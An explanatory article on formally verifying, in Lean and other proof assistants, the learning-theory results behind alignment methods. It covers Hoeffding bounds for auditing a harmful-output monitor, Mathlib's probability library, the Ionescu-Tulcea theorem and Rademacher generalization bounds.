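# Machine-checked proofs of the learning theory behind AI alignment methods

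## What does it mean to machine-check a theorem, and which theorems do alignment methods use?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of the work is experimental, with researchers training a model and then observing what it does. Many alignment methods also rest on theorems, mostly from learning theory, the part of mathematics that relates a model's behavior on data already seen to its behavior on new data. Authors and referees have traditionally checked these theorems by reading the proofs. A computer can now check every step instead, if a person or an AI system first writes the proof in a language the computer can process.

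Suppose a company runs a monitor, a program that reads another AI system's outputs and flags the harmful ones. Staff pick n = 10,000 cases at random, work out the right verdict on each, and count the monitor's mistakes to get an observed error rate. They want to know the true error rate over all the traffic the cases came from, which can differ from the observed rate by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, implies with 99% confidence that the true rate is at most about 0.0152 above the observed one. If the monitor made 120 mistakes, its observed rate is 0.0120 and, at that confidence, its true rate is at most about 0.0272.

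### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every inference. The one behind most of the work on learning theory is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, give an example about as short as they come:

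```lean
def odd (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The top line defines n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. The bottom line contains the statement that 3 is odd, followed by its proof, which consists of the number 1 and a command that makes Lean verify 3 = 2·1 + 1. If the 1 is replaced with a 2, Lean immediately rejects the proof because 2·2 + 1 is 5. De Moura (2026) showed this to an audience in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*.

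Nobody writes long proofs at that level of detail. Instead, a person or an AI system writes commands called tactics, each of which proves a goal or breaks it into smaller ones. Lean uses these to build a proof term, which spells out every inference, and then the kernel checks the term. The kernel is the small part of Lean that users have to trust, about 8,000 lines of C++ by Freer and Subramanian's count. The tactics and the search for a proof don't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects any incorrect term they produce. This makes proof assistants well suited to AI systems, since a proof that the kernel accepts is still valid even if a language model's other 999 attempts were wrong.

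Proofs also build on earlier proofs. In March 2026, Lean's main shared library, Mathlib, held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors. It defines probability, expectation and independence, and it includes a proof of Hoeffding's inequality, so anyone who wants to check the audit bound can reuse the hard part.

Two features of Lean, `sorry` and axioms, are important for interpreting claims about checked proofs. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing piece of a proof. The file still compiles, with a warning, and work can continue elsewhere as if the gap were closed. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, which ordinary mathematics uses constantly, and users can add others, including false ones. The Lean manual page *Axioms* deliberately adds a false axiom and derives 2 = 5 in a single line.

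Lean replaces each `sorry` with a special axiom, `sorryAx`, that can stand in for a proof of anything. The command `#print axioms` makes these gaps easy to find because it lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those that come in through other theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends running it even when the editor shows the check marks of a finished proof, since those marks still appear when the gap is in an earlier result that the theorem uses. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, the theorem doesn't depend on a `sorry` or any extra axiom.

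A theorem can rest on assumptions that do not appear in its axiom list. On a Lean forum, Pechersky and Rute (2022) discussed a lemma that takes "1 = 2" as a hypothesis and concludes that 3 = 4. Its axiom list is correctly empty, because "if 1 = 2 then 3 = 4" is a true statement. Similarly, the audit bound takes independence of the cases as a hypothesis, so its axiom list stays clean even if the staff picked the cases carelessly. Readers can find these hypotheses only by reading the theorem's statement.

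Some projects label results accordingly. *KAPPA* (2026), a system in which language-model agents use Lean to check the proofs in statistics papers, reserves "verified unconditionally" for results with no outside parameter left over, and "verified conditionally" for those that still need, say, a lemma from another paper. It requires such lemmas to enter as visible hypotheses, never as axioms. Somebody can later remove such a hypothesis by proving the lemma, but a proof can't establish that the cases in an audit are independent, because that depends on how people chose them.

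### How this differs from testing and from an AI reviewer

A software test runs a program on particular inputs, while a proof can cover every possible input. Freer and Subramanian use a toy access-control program that reads a list of "allow" and "deny" rules and should refuse access if a "deny" occurs anywhere. There are infinitely many such lists, so testing can't cover them all, but a few lines of induction on the length of the list prove that the program is correct for every one. Amazon uses the same technique for its authorization language, Cedar. Its engineers keep a 1,700-line model of Cedar in Lean with 5,700 lines of proofs, and this work turned up four bugs that testing had missed. Because the proofs are about the model and not the program that customers use, the engineers still run 100 million tests a night comparing the model with the 15,700 lines of Rust in production.

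The audit falls between the two. It tests the monitor, and the theorem establishes how much one can conclude from a test of that size. Nobody proves anything about the monitor itself, which may well be a neural network too large to reason about.

An AI reviewer that reads an ordinary proof and gives a verdict is a third, much weaker kind of check. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and compared the grades that human experts and language models gave to 48 of these solutions. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 even when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53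 without them.

Research papers are even harder to check. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors later admitted. A small model, GPT-5.4 mini, missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight passes. On a separate set of AI-written proofs, the stronger GPT-5.5 caught 54% of the errors that human referees had found. This rose to 66% when a model first rewrote the proof as self-contained blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, and to 71% with repeated runs. The improvement fits Barkallah and colleagues' explanation of why formal proofs are easy to check, which is that every step has exactly one meaning and each lemma can be checked separately.

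A persuasive text can sway newer models as well as older ones, though the newer ones will surely score better. In one case from *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of AI grading on university mathematics, the problem asked for a proof of a false statement. Human graders gave the submitted "proofs" zero, but the AI judges rewarded them. A kernel can't be swayed this way, but it can establish only that a statement follows from the definitions and hypotheses, not that it is the statement its author intended.

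### Learning theory in outline

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, set out the basic notions both in mathematics and in Lean. There is a data distribution μ, which nobody knows and from which the cases come. There is a model h, and a loss ℓ(h, x), a number for how badly h does on case x. The expected loss is the average over the whole distribution, and the sample loss is the average over the n cases x₁, …, xₙ that someone has collected:

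$$L(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\ell(h,x)], \qquad \hat L(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h,x_i).$$

For the monitor, x is an output together with its correct verdict, and the loss is 1 when the monitor's verdict is wrong and 0 otherwise. L is the true error rate, L̂ is the observed error rate, and the difference between them is the generalization gap. This gap can be large. For example, a monitor that stores 10,000 cases with their answers and flips a coin on anything else has a sample loss of 0 on those cases and an expected loss of 0.5 on new ones.

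Most theorems about the gap assume that every case is drawn independently from the same μ, so knowing some of the cases gives no information about the others. They also have a confidence level, 1 − δ, where δ limits the probability of drawing a sample for which the bound fails. For the audit δ is 0.01, so if the company repeated the audit many times on fresh cases, at most 1% of the repetitions would, in the long run, yield a bound below the true rate.

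Hoeffding's inequality applies to a monitor that was fixed before the audit began. If the team tries 1,000 candidate monitors on the same 10,000 cases and keeps the best, its score is probably partly due to luck. The simple remedy is to allow each candidate only a thousandth of the 1%, which widens the margin from 0.0152 to 0.0240. Training searches over far more candidates, usually infinitely many, so learning theorists need finer tools, such as Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise.

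### Where alignment methods use such theorems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's judgments, starts with a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a score r to the comparisons. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, people prefer answer a to answer b with probability 1/(1 + e^{−(r(a) − r(b))}), so they prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. The relevant theorem is a generalization bound, under which a reward model that fits its sample of comparisons should also fit new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves such a bound using Rademacher complexity.

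Developers then train a policy, the model that writes the answers, to score well on the learned reward. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the gap between this policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of feedback, so quadrupling the feedback halves the gap. The result holds only if the feedback covers the features that matter, and the paper warns against applying it in safety-critical settings without accounting for the possibility that the reward model has the wrong form.

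In reinforcement learning more generally, a system learns from rewards as it acts, and the theorems concern whether an algorithm converges and how much it loses while learning. For learning from comparisons that arrive over T rounds, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that the total loss compared with the best policy grows like log T, rather than the √T of an earlier analysis. At T = 10,000, ignoring constants, log T is about 9 and √T is 100.

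Debate is a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Its theorems come mostly from complexity theory and concern which questions the judge can settle correctly when both systems argue well.

Monitoring requires estimating error rates from audits, as in the running example. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies a continuous version of this problem, in which an algorithm chooses which AI decisions to send to a human and keeps the fraction of errors that escape audit under a set limit. The error guarantees need no assumption about how the cases arise, not even that they are independent. One experiment applied the method to screening harmful requests to language models.

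### The audit bound, in mathematics and in Lean

Write Lᵢ for the monitor's loss on case i, p for its true error rate, and L̄ for the observed rate. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form for bounded independent variables. For losses between 0 and 1 it becomes

$$P\big(p \ge \bar L + \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the version with a confidence level, which course notes such as UBC's *Concentration inequalities* also state. With probability at least 1 − δ,

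$$p \;\le\; \bar L + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{20{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{4.605}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.0152.$$

The proof is short, and it pays to see where each assumption does its work. Let Dᵢ = p − Lᵢ, which has mean zero. For any t > 0, Markov's inequality (a non-negative variable exceeds a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c) gives

$$P\Big(\sum D_i \ge n\varepsilon\Big) \le e^{-tn\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\sum D_i}\big].$$

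The expectation on the right splits into a product of n factors E[e^{tDᵢ}] only because the cases are independent. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's lemma, which requires bounded losses, implies that each factor is at most e^{t²/8}. The whole bound is therefore e^{−tnε + nt²/8}. It is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals e^{−2nε²}.

Mathlib's *Sub-Gaussian random variables* contains both the lemma and the inequality. In simplified Lean, with the proof left out, the audit bound looks like this:

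```lean
theorem audit_bound [IsProbabilityMeasure μ]
    (L : ℕ → Ω → ℝ) (p : ℝ)
    (h_meas  : ∀ i, Measurable (L i))
    (h_bdd   : ∀ i ω, 0 ≤ L i ω ∧ L i ω ≤ 1)
    (h_mean  : ∀ i, μ[L i] = p)
    (h_indep : iIndepFun L μ) :
    μ.real {ω | (∑ i ∈ range 10000, L i ω) / 10000 + 0.0152 ≤ p} ≤ 0.01
```

Here ω is one possible outcome of the whole audit, and `L i ω` is the loss on case i in that outcome. Everything between the theorem's name and the last colon is setup or hypothesis. The last line is the conclusion that the true rate exceeds the observed rate by at least 0.0152 with probability at most 1%.

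| Line | Meaning for the audit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `h_meas` | Each loss is measurable, so probabilities and averages of it exist | Hypothesis |
| `h_bdd` | Each loss lies between 0 and 1 | Hypothesis, true by design for right-or-wrong verdicts |
| `h_mean` | Every case has the same expected loss p | Hypothesis about how staff sampled |
| `h_indep` | The cases are independent | Hypothesis about how staff sampled |
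| Last line | The 1% bound follows from the lines above | The kernel checks this |

The kernel also checks the arithmetic. With a margin of 0.0152, the exponential is about 0.0098, which is below 0.01. If the author had rounded the margin down to 0.0151, the exponential would be about 0.0105 and this proof would fail.

Most of the practical risk comes from the sampling hypotheses. Suppose the 10,000 cases came from only 100 users, each of whom sent essentially the same request 100 times. The audit then has about 100 independent cases, and the correct margin is 0.152, ten times as wide. The Lean theorem is still true, but it does not apply to the 10,000 cases because they are not independent.

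The labels may also be wrong, and nothing in the file accounts for this. `L i` is supposed to be 1 when the monitor was wrong, but staff record a 1 when they think it was wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) analyzes this problem for human audits of AI outputs. The accuracy estimate can be corrected if the auditors' error rates are known. Otherwise, one human label per case generally isn't enough to determine the true accuracy, however many cases there are.

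Hoeffding's inequality also gives a rather loose bound. If the monitor made no mistakes in 10,000 cases, the bound on its true error rate would be 0.0152. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes, would be about 0.00046, or about 33 times lower. The difference can matter a lot with small samples. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) tested rules that let a classifier answer alone only where its error rate provably stays within a set limit, using 200 calibration cases and 90% confidence. The rule based on Hoeffding never exceeded the limit, but it certified no cases in 8 of 9 settings. At that sample size, Hoeffding adds a margin of at least 0.076 to the observed error rate, so the rule can't certify a 5% limit even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

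## How much of the underlying probability theory is already in proof libraries?

The audit bound takes only a few lines of Lean because Mathlib already contains Hoeffding's inequality. Other theorems about learning need conditional expectations, random processes that never stop, or distances between distributions. If Mathlib lacks one of these, anyone who wants to check the theorem has to formalize it first.

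### What Mathlib holds

Modern probability rests on measure theory, which assigns probabilities to events (sets of possible outcomes) and defines an expectation as an integral over outcomes. Mathlib covers the basics well, so *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), a formalization of a probability textbook, often only has to connect the book's definitions to Mathlib's. For the monotone convergence theorem, which lets one exchange a limit and an integral for an increasing sequence of non-negative functions, most of the work is proving that the book's integral equals Mathlib's. Mathlib's version of the theorem then applies.

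Much of the rest uses transition kernels. A kernel κ assigns to each starting point x a probability distribution κ(x) over what comes next. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) gives a toy example in which the next day is good with probability 0.8 after a good day and 0.4 after a bad day. Mathlib also uses kernels for conditional distributions. It can split the joint distribution of X and Y into the distribution of X and a kernel that gives the distribution of Y for each value of X. This works if Y takes values in a standard Borel space, a class that includes most spaces in applied mathematics.

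The proof of that splitting theorem relies on martingales, random processes whose expected next value, given the past, equals their current value. Ying and Degenne had already contributed the main convergence results for martingales in *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib* (2022). By these results, a martingale converges with probability one if its average absolute value stays below a fixed bound.

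Mathlib has Hoeffding's inequality in a more general form than the audit needs. A random variable X is sub-Gaussian with constant σ² if E[e^{uX}] ≤ e^{u²σ²/2} for every real u. If X₁, …, Xₙ are independent and each has this property, then

$$P\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n X_i \ge t\Big) \le \exp\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2n\sigma^2}\Big).$$

For the audit, Xᵢ is the true error rate minus the loss on case i. Hoeffding's lemma gives σ² = 1/4, and with t = nε the right-hand side becomes e^{−2nε²}, as in the audit bound.

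The general form is useful when cases are not independent. Suppose the audit team looks at each day's results before deciding where to sample next. A similar bound holds for the sum of the deviations, as long as each one is sub-Gaussian given everything that came before. Mathlib has a lemma for adding these deviations. If one has constant a, and the next has constant b given the past, their sum has constant a + b. Degenne's original definition was too weak to prove this lemma. It required e^{uX} to have a finite mean given almost every individual past, but the mean can still be infinite after averaging over all pasts, so Degenne strengthened the condition.

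### The central limit theorem

The central limit theorem states that a suitably scaled sum of many independent, identically distributed variables with finite variance is approximately normal. In *Status of the Central limit theorem*, Dekker (2023) asked a Lean forum about progress on the theorem, and Degenne called it "one of the most embarrassing gaps in our probability library". By September 2025 a volunteer, Miyahara Kō, had reduced the remaining work to two lemmas. Within a day another forum member posted proofs of both that an AI system from the company Harmonic had produced. Miyahara added them, and `#print axioms` then listed only Lean's three standard axioms. That proof was in a repository separate from Mathlib, but Mathlib's module *Central limit theorem* now contains the theorem for real-valued variables.

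Learning theory probably lost little from the delay in formalizing the central limit theorem. In April 2025 Degenne knew of no formalization project that urgently needed it, and the audit suggests why. The normal approximation would give a margin of about 0.0025, far better than Hoeffding's 0.0152, but the theorem doesn't bound the approximation's error at n = 10,000. The Berry–Esseen theorem does, but if the true error rate is 0.012, its bound on the error in the approximate probability is about 0.04, four times the audit's total failure allowance of 0.01. Polarnova has published Berry–Esseen bounds in a Lean package outside Mathlib.

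### Why an infinite training run needs the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem

Many theorems about training conclude that the model's parameters converge with probability one. No finite part of a run determines whether it converges, so stating such a theorem requires a probability measure on infinite sequences. But a training algorithm provides only the probabilities of the next step, given everything so far.

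In the weather example, if today is good, the next two days are good–good with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, good–bad with 0.16, bad–good with 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and bad–bad with 0.12. The two cases that begin with a good day add up to 0.80, so the two-day table agrees with the one-day table. Consistent tables like this can be made for any number of days. But 50 good days in a row have a probability of about 0.000014, and every infinite sequence has probability 0, so listing the sequences with their probabilities can't define the measure. The measure must still give a probability to statements such as "the share of good days tends to two-thirds", which has probability 1.

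The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem provides the missing measure. Let κₜ be the kernel that gives the distribution of step t + 1 from the whole history up to step t. When the possible outcomes are countable, the probability of a finite path is a product:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid x_0) = \kappa_0(x_1 \mid x_0)\,\kappa_1(x_2 \mid x_0,x_1)\cdots\kappa_{n-1}(x_n \mid x_0,\dots,x_{n-1}).$$

The theorem states that exactly one probability measure on infinite sequences agrees with these finite-path probabilities for every n. An integral version covers continuous quantities such as a network's weights, and the theorem places no restriction on the spaces involved.

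*A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) starts the proof from events that depend on finitely many steps, whose probabilities the formula already gives. A standard theorem of Carathéodory extends these probabilities to all measurable events, provided that the probability of Aₙ falls to 0 whenever such events A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … have no sequence in common. Suppose instead that the probabilities stay at or above some ε > 0. The probability of Aₙ is the average, over the first step x₁, of its conditional probability given x₁. These conditional probabilities never rise as n grows, and their limit still averages at least ε, so some x₁ keeps them at or above ε for every n. With that x₁ fixed, the same argument gives an x₂, and so on. Once the finitely many steps that Aₙ depends on are fixed, its conditional probability is either 0 or 1, and it must be 1 because it is at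 least ε. The constructed sequence therefore lies in every Aₙ, contradicting the assumption that these events have no sequence in common.

In Lean the result is a kernel called `traj`:

```lean
def traj (a : ℕ) : Kernel (Π i : Iic a, X i) (Π n, X n)
```

Marion's formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem constructs a function that takes the history of a run up to step a and returns a distribution over the whole run. Marion also proves that, given the first b steps, the expected value of any integrable quantity is its average over runs that continue from those steps. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) uses the theorem to turn a kernel and a starting distribution into a measure on the infinite paths of a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state.

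The hardest part to formalize was the composition of a long chain of kernels, which mathematicians write with three dots. Mathematicians treat (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) as the same space, but they are different types in Lean, so the kernels in the chain can't be composed directly. Marion solved this by having every kernel take a whole history and return a longer one.

If none of the kernels depends on the past, the theorem gives an infinite sequence of independent samples. The audit bound also relies on this result, because its Lean statement assumes an infinite sequence of independent losses, of which the audit uses the first 10,000. If no such sequence existed, the bound would still be true, but there would be no case it applied to.

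### General measures or finite distributions

A project can avoid much of this machinery if its random quantities take only finitely many values. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, did so for a theorem about debate. Slightly simplified, the definition is:

```lean
structure Prob (α : Type) where
  prob : α →₀ ℝ
  prob_nonneg : ∀ x, 0 ≤ prob x
  total : prob.sum (fun _ p ↦ p) = 1
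```

The symbol `→₀` means that only finitely many outcomes have non-zero probability. The expectation of g is then the finite sum of p(x)·g(x), which always exists.

A random variable with infinitely many possible values may not have a finite expectation. Let X equal 2ᵏ with probability 2⁻ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3, …. Each k contributes 1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite. Lean requires every expression to have a value, and Mathlib gives a real-valued integral the value 0 when the function isn't integrable. Mathlib therefore assigns expectation 0 to both X and 1 − X, although their sum is always 1 and has expectation 1. To rule out such cases, the theorem that expectations add requires both variables to be integrable, and a proof must establish this each time it uses the theorem. Proofs about finite distributions need neither these integrability conditions nor the measurability conditions.

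The audit would fit the finite setting, since 10,000 right-or-wrong verdicts have finitely many possible outcomes (2^10,000). The theorem could then drop the hypothesis `h_meas`, but it would still need the hypotheses about the mean and independence.

General measures can make even obvious facts awkward to prove. If a run continues from a given history, its early steps should match that history with probability one. Marion couldn't prove this in Lean for arbitrary spaces, because the set of matching runs may not be measurable, and had to prove a statement about joint distributions instead. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2025) describes a more routine difficulty. On paper, "random variable" implies measurability, but in Lean measurability is a separate hypothesis that someone has to supply each time.

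Irving found integrability annoying enough to avoid, but was "not perfectly confident this is the right design decision". Without it, the design can't represent normally distributed noise, the number of coin tosses until the first head, or an infinite run of any system, even a two-state model of the weather. It works well for a debate with a fixed number of rounds, but not for convergence with probability one. Zhang's environments have finitely many states and actions, but the proofs still need general measures because the paths are infinite. Zhang knows of no earlier paper on reinforcement learning theory that worked through all the measurability and integrability conditions. Zhang thinks these conditions probably hold in the finite-state case, but that some published results for infinite state spaces may need extra assumptions.

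### Rocq and Isabelle

Lean can't directly import proofs from other proof assistants, so each assistant needs its own library. The main probability library for learning theory in Coq, now called Rocq, is IBM's FormalML. *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun, 2022) developed FormalML's probability theory to prove Dvoretzky's theorem, a general convergence result for algorithms that learn from noisy observations. The library covers general measures, conditional expectation and random processes that unfold over time.

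FormalML often gives one concept two definitions and proves them equivalent, so that a proof can use whichever is easier. One example is the smallest σ-algebra (a collection of events closed under complements and countable unions) that contains certain starting events. The textbook definition takes the intersection of all σ-algebras that contain them, which is short but offers no convenient way to prove things by induction. Vajjha and colleagues therefore also define it by repeatedly adding complements and countable unions to the starting events. Rocq also has infinite products of probability measures, which Shinnar and Trager formalized in 2022, about three years before Marion's version for Lean.

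Isabelle covered several of these topics even earlier. Its standard probability library includes Avigad and Serafin's *The Central Limit Theorem*, and a journal article on that proof appeared in 2017. Hölzl formalized the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem in Isabelle the same year, but his version uses the same space at every step, while Marion's allows a different one each time. A formalization of martingales followed in 2023. Lean no longer lags well behind on the central limit theorem or infinite runs, though an old survey could easily give that impression.

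### What is thin or missing in Lean

Several topics are only partly in Mathlib, while separate Lean repositories contain more. Mathlib grows quickly, so the dates matter.

| Topic | In Mathlib | In other Lean repositories |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Definition and a few properties (October 2025, Degenne) | Chain rule and data-processing inequality |
| Entropy | Not yet submitted (October 2025, Degenne) | Entropy on finite sets |
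| Markov chains | Measure on infinite paths, but not the lemmas that derive conditional independence from the kernels (October 2025, Degenne) | Long-run distribution of finite chains (Zhang) |
| Brownian motion | Some components, with merging under way (December 2025, Degenne and colleagues) | Full construction |

The first row is probably the most important for alignment. KL divergence measures how far one distribution μ is from another, ν, as the sum of μ(x) ln(μ(x)/ν(x)). Developers commonly use it to penalize a language model for drifting from a reference model during training. The data-processing inequality states that passing both distributions through the same kernel can't increase the divergence. In the weather example, the chance of good weather tomorrow is 0.8 after a good day and 0.4 after a bad one, and the divergence between these two forecasts is about 0.335. For the day after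 tomorrow, the chances are 0.72 and 0.56, and the divergence falls to about 0.054.

Work on formalizing continuous-time probability is moving quickly. Brownian motion is the standard random process with continuous paths and independent, normally distributed increments. Because it runs in continuous time rather than numbered steps, Degenne and colleagues constructed it with Kolmogorov's extension theorem instead of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. In December 2025 they had not yet proved that it is a martingale. By June 2026 *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (2026) had built on a fixed version of their repository.

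Mathlib's support for differential equations is also limited. Convergence proofs in reinforcement learning have traditionally compared the noisy algorithm with the solution of an ordinary differential equation. Zhang found that this approach was not easy to formalize in Mathlib and instead used a proof based on a theorem of Robbins and Siegmund.

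## Which generalization bounds have been machine-checked?

The audit bound doesn't cover a model's performance on its own training data, because the model was chosen to fit that data. A uniform bound does, because it limits the generalization gap of every model in a class at once, including whichever one is chosen. Several uniform bounds now have machine-checked proofs, and they differ mainly in how they measure the size of the class.

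### Counting parameter settings

The crudest measure of size is the number of models. Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, used it in Coq. They applied Hoeffding's inequality to every possible setting of a neural network's weights and added up the failure probabilities. If the weights take B bits to store, there are at most 2^B settings, and the margin becomes

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

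Their smallest network for recognizing handwritten digits took up 15,944 bits, at 2 bits per weight, and was trained on 240,000 images. With δ = 10⁻⁹ the margin is 0.152, so a training accuracy of 92.5% guarantees about 77% on new images. A version with 16-bit weights reached 95.8% in training, but its guarantee was only 53% because it had eight times as many bits. Testing either network on 40,000 fresh images would require a margin of only 0.016, because the network is fixed before the test, like the audited monitor.

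The theorem assumes nothing about how training works, so it covers networks trained outside Coq. But it takes two textbook inequalities about KL divergence as axioms.

### The Rademacher bound, step by step

Counting is useless for real-valued weights, which have infinitely many settings. Rademacher complexity instead measures how well a class F can match random signs. Toss a fair coin for each case to get σᵢ = +1 or −1, and let

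$$R_n(F) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in F}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(x_i)\Big|.$$

The supremum (sup) is the least upper bound, which equals the maximum if there is one. Two distinct cases have four equally likely sign patterns. A class containing only the constants +1 and −1 matches two of them perfectly and scores 0 on the other two, so its complexity is 1/2. A class containing all four labelings always matches, so its complexity is 1. A class that can memorize any sample has complexity 1 however large n is.

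Sonoda and colleagues, whose work appeared at the theorem-proving conference ITP in 2026, checked the standard bound in Lean. If the cases are independent and every f in F has values between −b and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sup_{f\in F}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i) - \mathbb{E}f(x)\Big| \;\le\; 2R_n(F) + b\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Call the left-hand side G. The proof bounds the mean of G and then shows that G rarely lies far above its mean.

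It starts with a ghost sample x′₁, …, x′ₙ, a second set of independent cases that nobody collects and that exists only in the proof. The expected value of f equals the mean of its average over the ghost sample. Since the supremum of a mean is never larger than the mean of the suprema,

$$\mathbb{E}[G] \le \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f}\Big|\frac1n\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-f(x_i')\big)\Big|.$$

The next step is symmetrization. Swapping xᵢ with x′ᵢ leaves their joint distribution unchanged but flips the sign of the i-th term. Multiplying every term by a random sign therefore leaves the expectation unchanged too. The triangle inequality then splits the sum into two halves, one for each sample, and each contributes at most Rₙ(F):

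$$\mathbb{E}[G] \le \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f}\Big|\frac1n\sum_i \sigma_i\big(f(x_i)-f(x_i')\big)\Big| \le 2R_n(F).$$

The remaining step is to bound how far G deviates from its mean. Replacing a single case changes each average by at most 2b/n, so G also changes by at most 2b/n (the bounded-differences property). By McDiarmid's inequality, if changing any one of n independent inputs changes G by at most c, then G exceeds its mean by ε with probability at most exp(−2ε²/(nc²)). For c = 2b/n, this is exp(−nε²/(2b²)). Setting it equal to δ and solving for ε gives the last term of the bound.

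### The bound for a linear monitor

A linear predictor gives input x the score ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the products of their coordinates. Suppose that w and x have norm at most 1, so b = 1. The w that best matches a given set of signs points in the direction of Σσᵢxᵢ, so the supremum is the norm of (1/n)Σσᵢxᵢ. When one squares this norm and averages over the signs, the cross terms vanish and at most n · 1/n² = 1/n remains. Hence Rₙ(F) ≤ 1/√n, and for n = 10,000 at 99% confidence the bound is

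$$2\cdot 0.01 + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 100}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.020 + 0.030 \approx 0.050.$$

The first term accounts for choosing w after seeing the data. The second term is twice the audit's margin of 0.0152, because the scores range over an interval of length 2 instead of 1. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features.

To turn this bound on average scores into a bound on the error rate, we can code the right verdict as y = +1 or −1 and apply the bound to the inputs yx, which also have norm at most 1. The margin y⟨w, x⟩ is then positive when the score has the right sign. If a monitor's average margin on its training cases is 0.90, its expected margin is at least about 0.85. A wrong verdict means a margin of 0 or less, and no margin exceeds 1, so the true error rate is at most about 0.15. This bound is much weaker than the 0.0272 from the audit, but it requires no cases beyond the training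 set.

The group's repository, *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*, contains a full proof of this linear bound, along with versions for kernel methods and for weights with a bounded sum of absolute values. It also has bounds on excess risk, which is how far a model's expected loss is above that of the best model in the class. If every model's sample loss is within 0.05 of its expected loss, the model with the lowest sample loss has an expected loss at most 0.10 above the best model's, since each of the two sample losses can be off by 0.05.

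Rₙ(F) depends on the unknown data distribution, so the repository also has a version of the bound that uses the complexity of the observed sample, which people can calculate. A more important gap is that the repository so far has a contraction inequality only for finite classes. This inequality is needed to move from scores to a curved loss, such as the logarithmic loss that developers use to fit reward models. The repository lists explicit covering estimates for neural networks with bounded weights as future work.

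### When a supremum has no probability

The proof above takes the mean of G and bounds its probabilities, so G has to be measurable. Textbooks often skip this point, but Lean requires a proof, and for some classes no proof exists. G exceeds a level c exactly when some f in the class has a gap above c, so the event that G exceeds c is a union of one event for each f. A union of countably many measurable events is measurable, but a union of uncountably many may not be.

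Let A be a non-measurable set of numbers between 0 and 1, and for each a in A, let f_a be 1 at a and 0 everywhere else. Each f_a is measurable and has mean 0 under the uniform distribution. But with a sample of one case x, the largest gap G is 1 if x lies in A and 0 otherwise. The event G = 1 is then the event that x lies in A, which has no defined probability.

Sonoda and colleagues first prove their theorem for countable classes, then extend it to classes where the parameters have a countable dense subset and f_w(x) varies continuously with w for every x. For linear predictors, the weights with rational coordinates are countable and come arbitrarily close to any w. If some w has a gap of 0.06, rational weights near it have gaps arbitrarily close to 0.06, because the sample average varies continuously with w and, for bounded functions, so does the expected value. The supremum over rational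 weights therefore equals the supremum over all weights. The outputs of networks with real weights and continuous activation functions also vary continuously with the weights.

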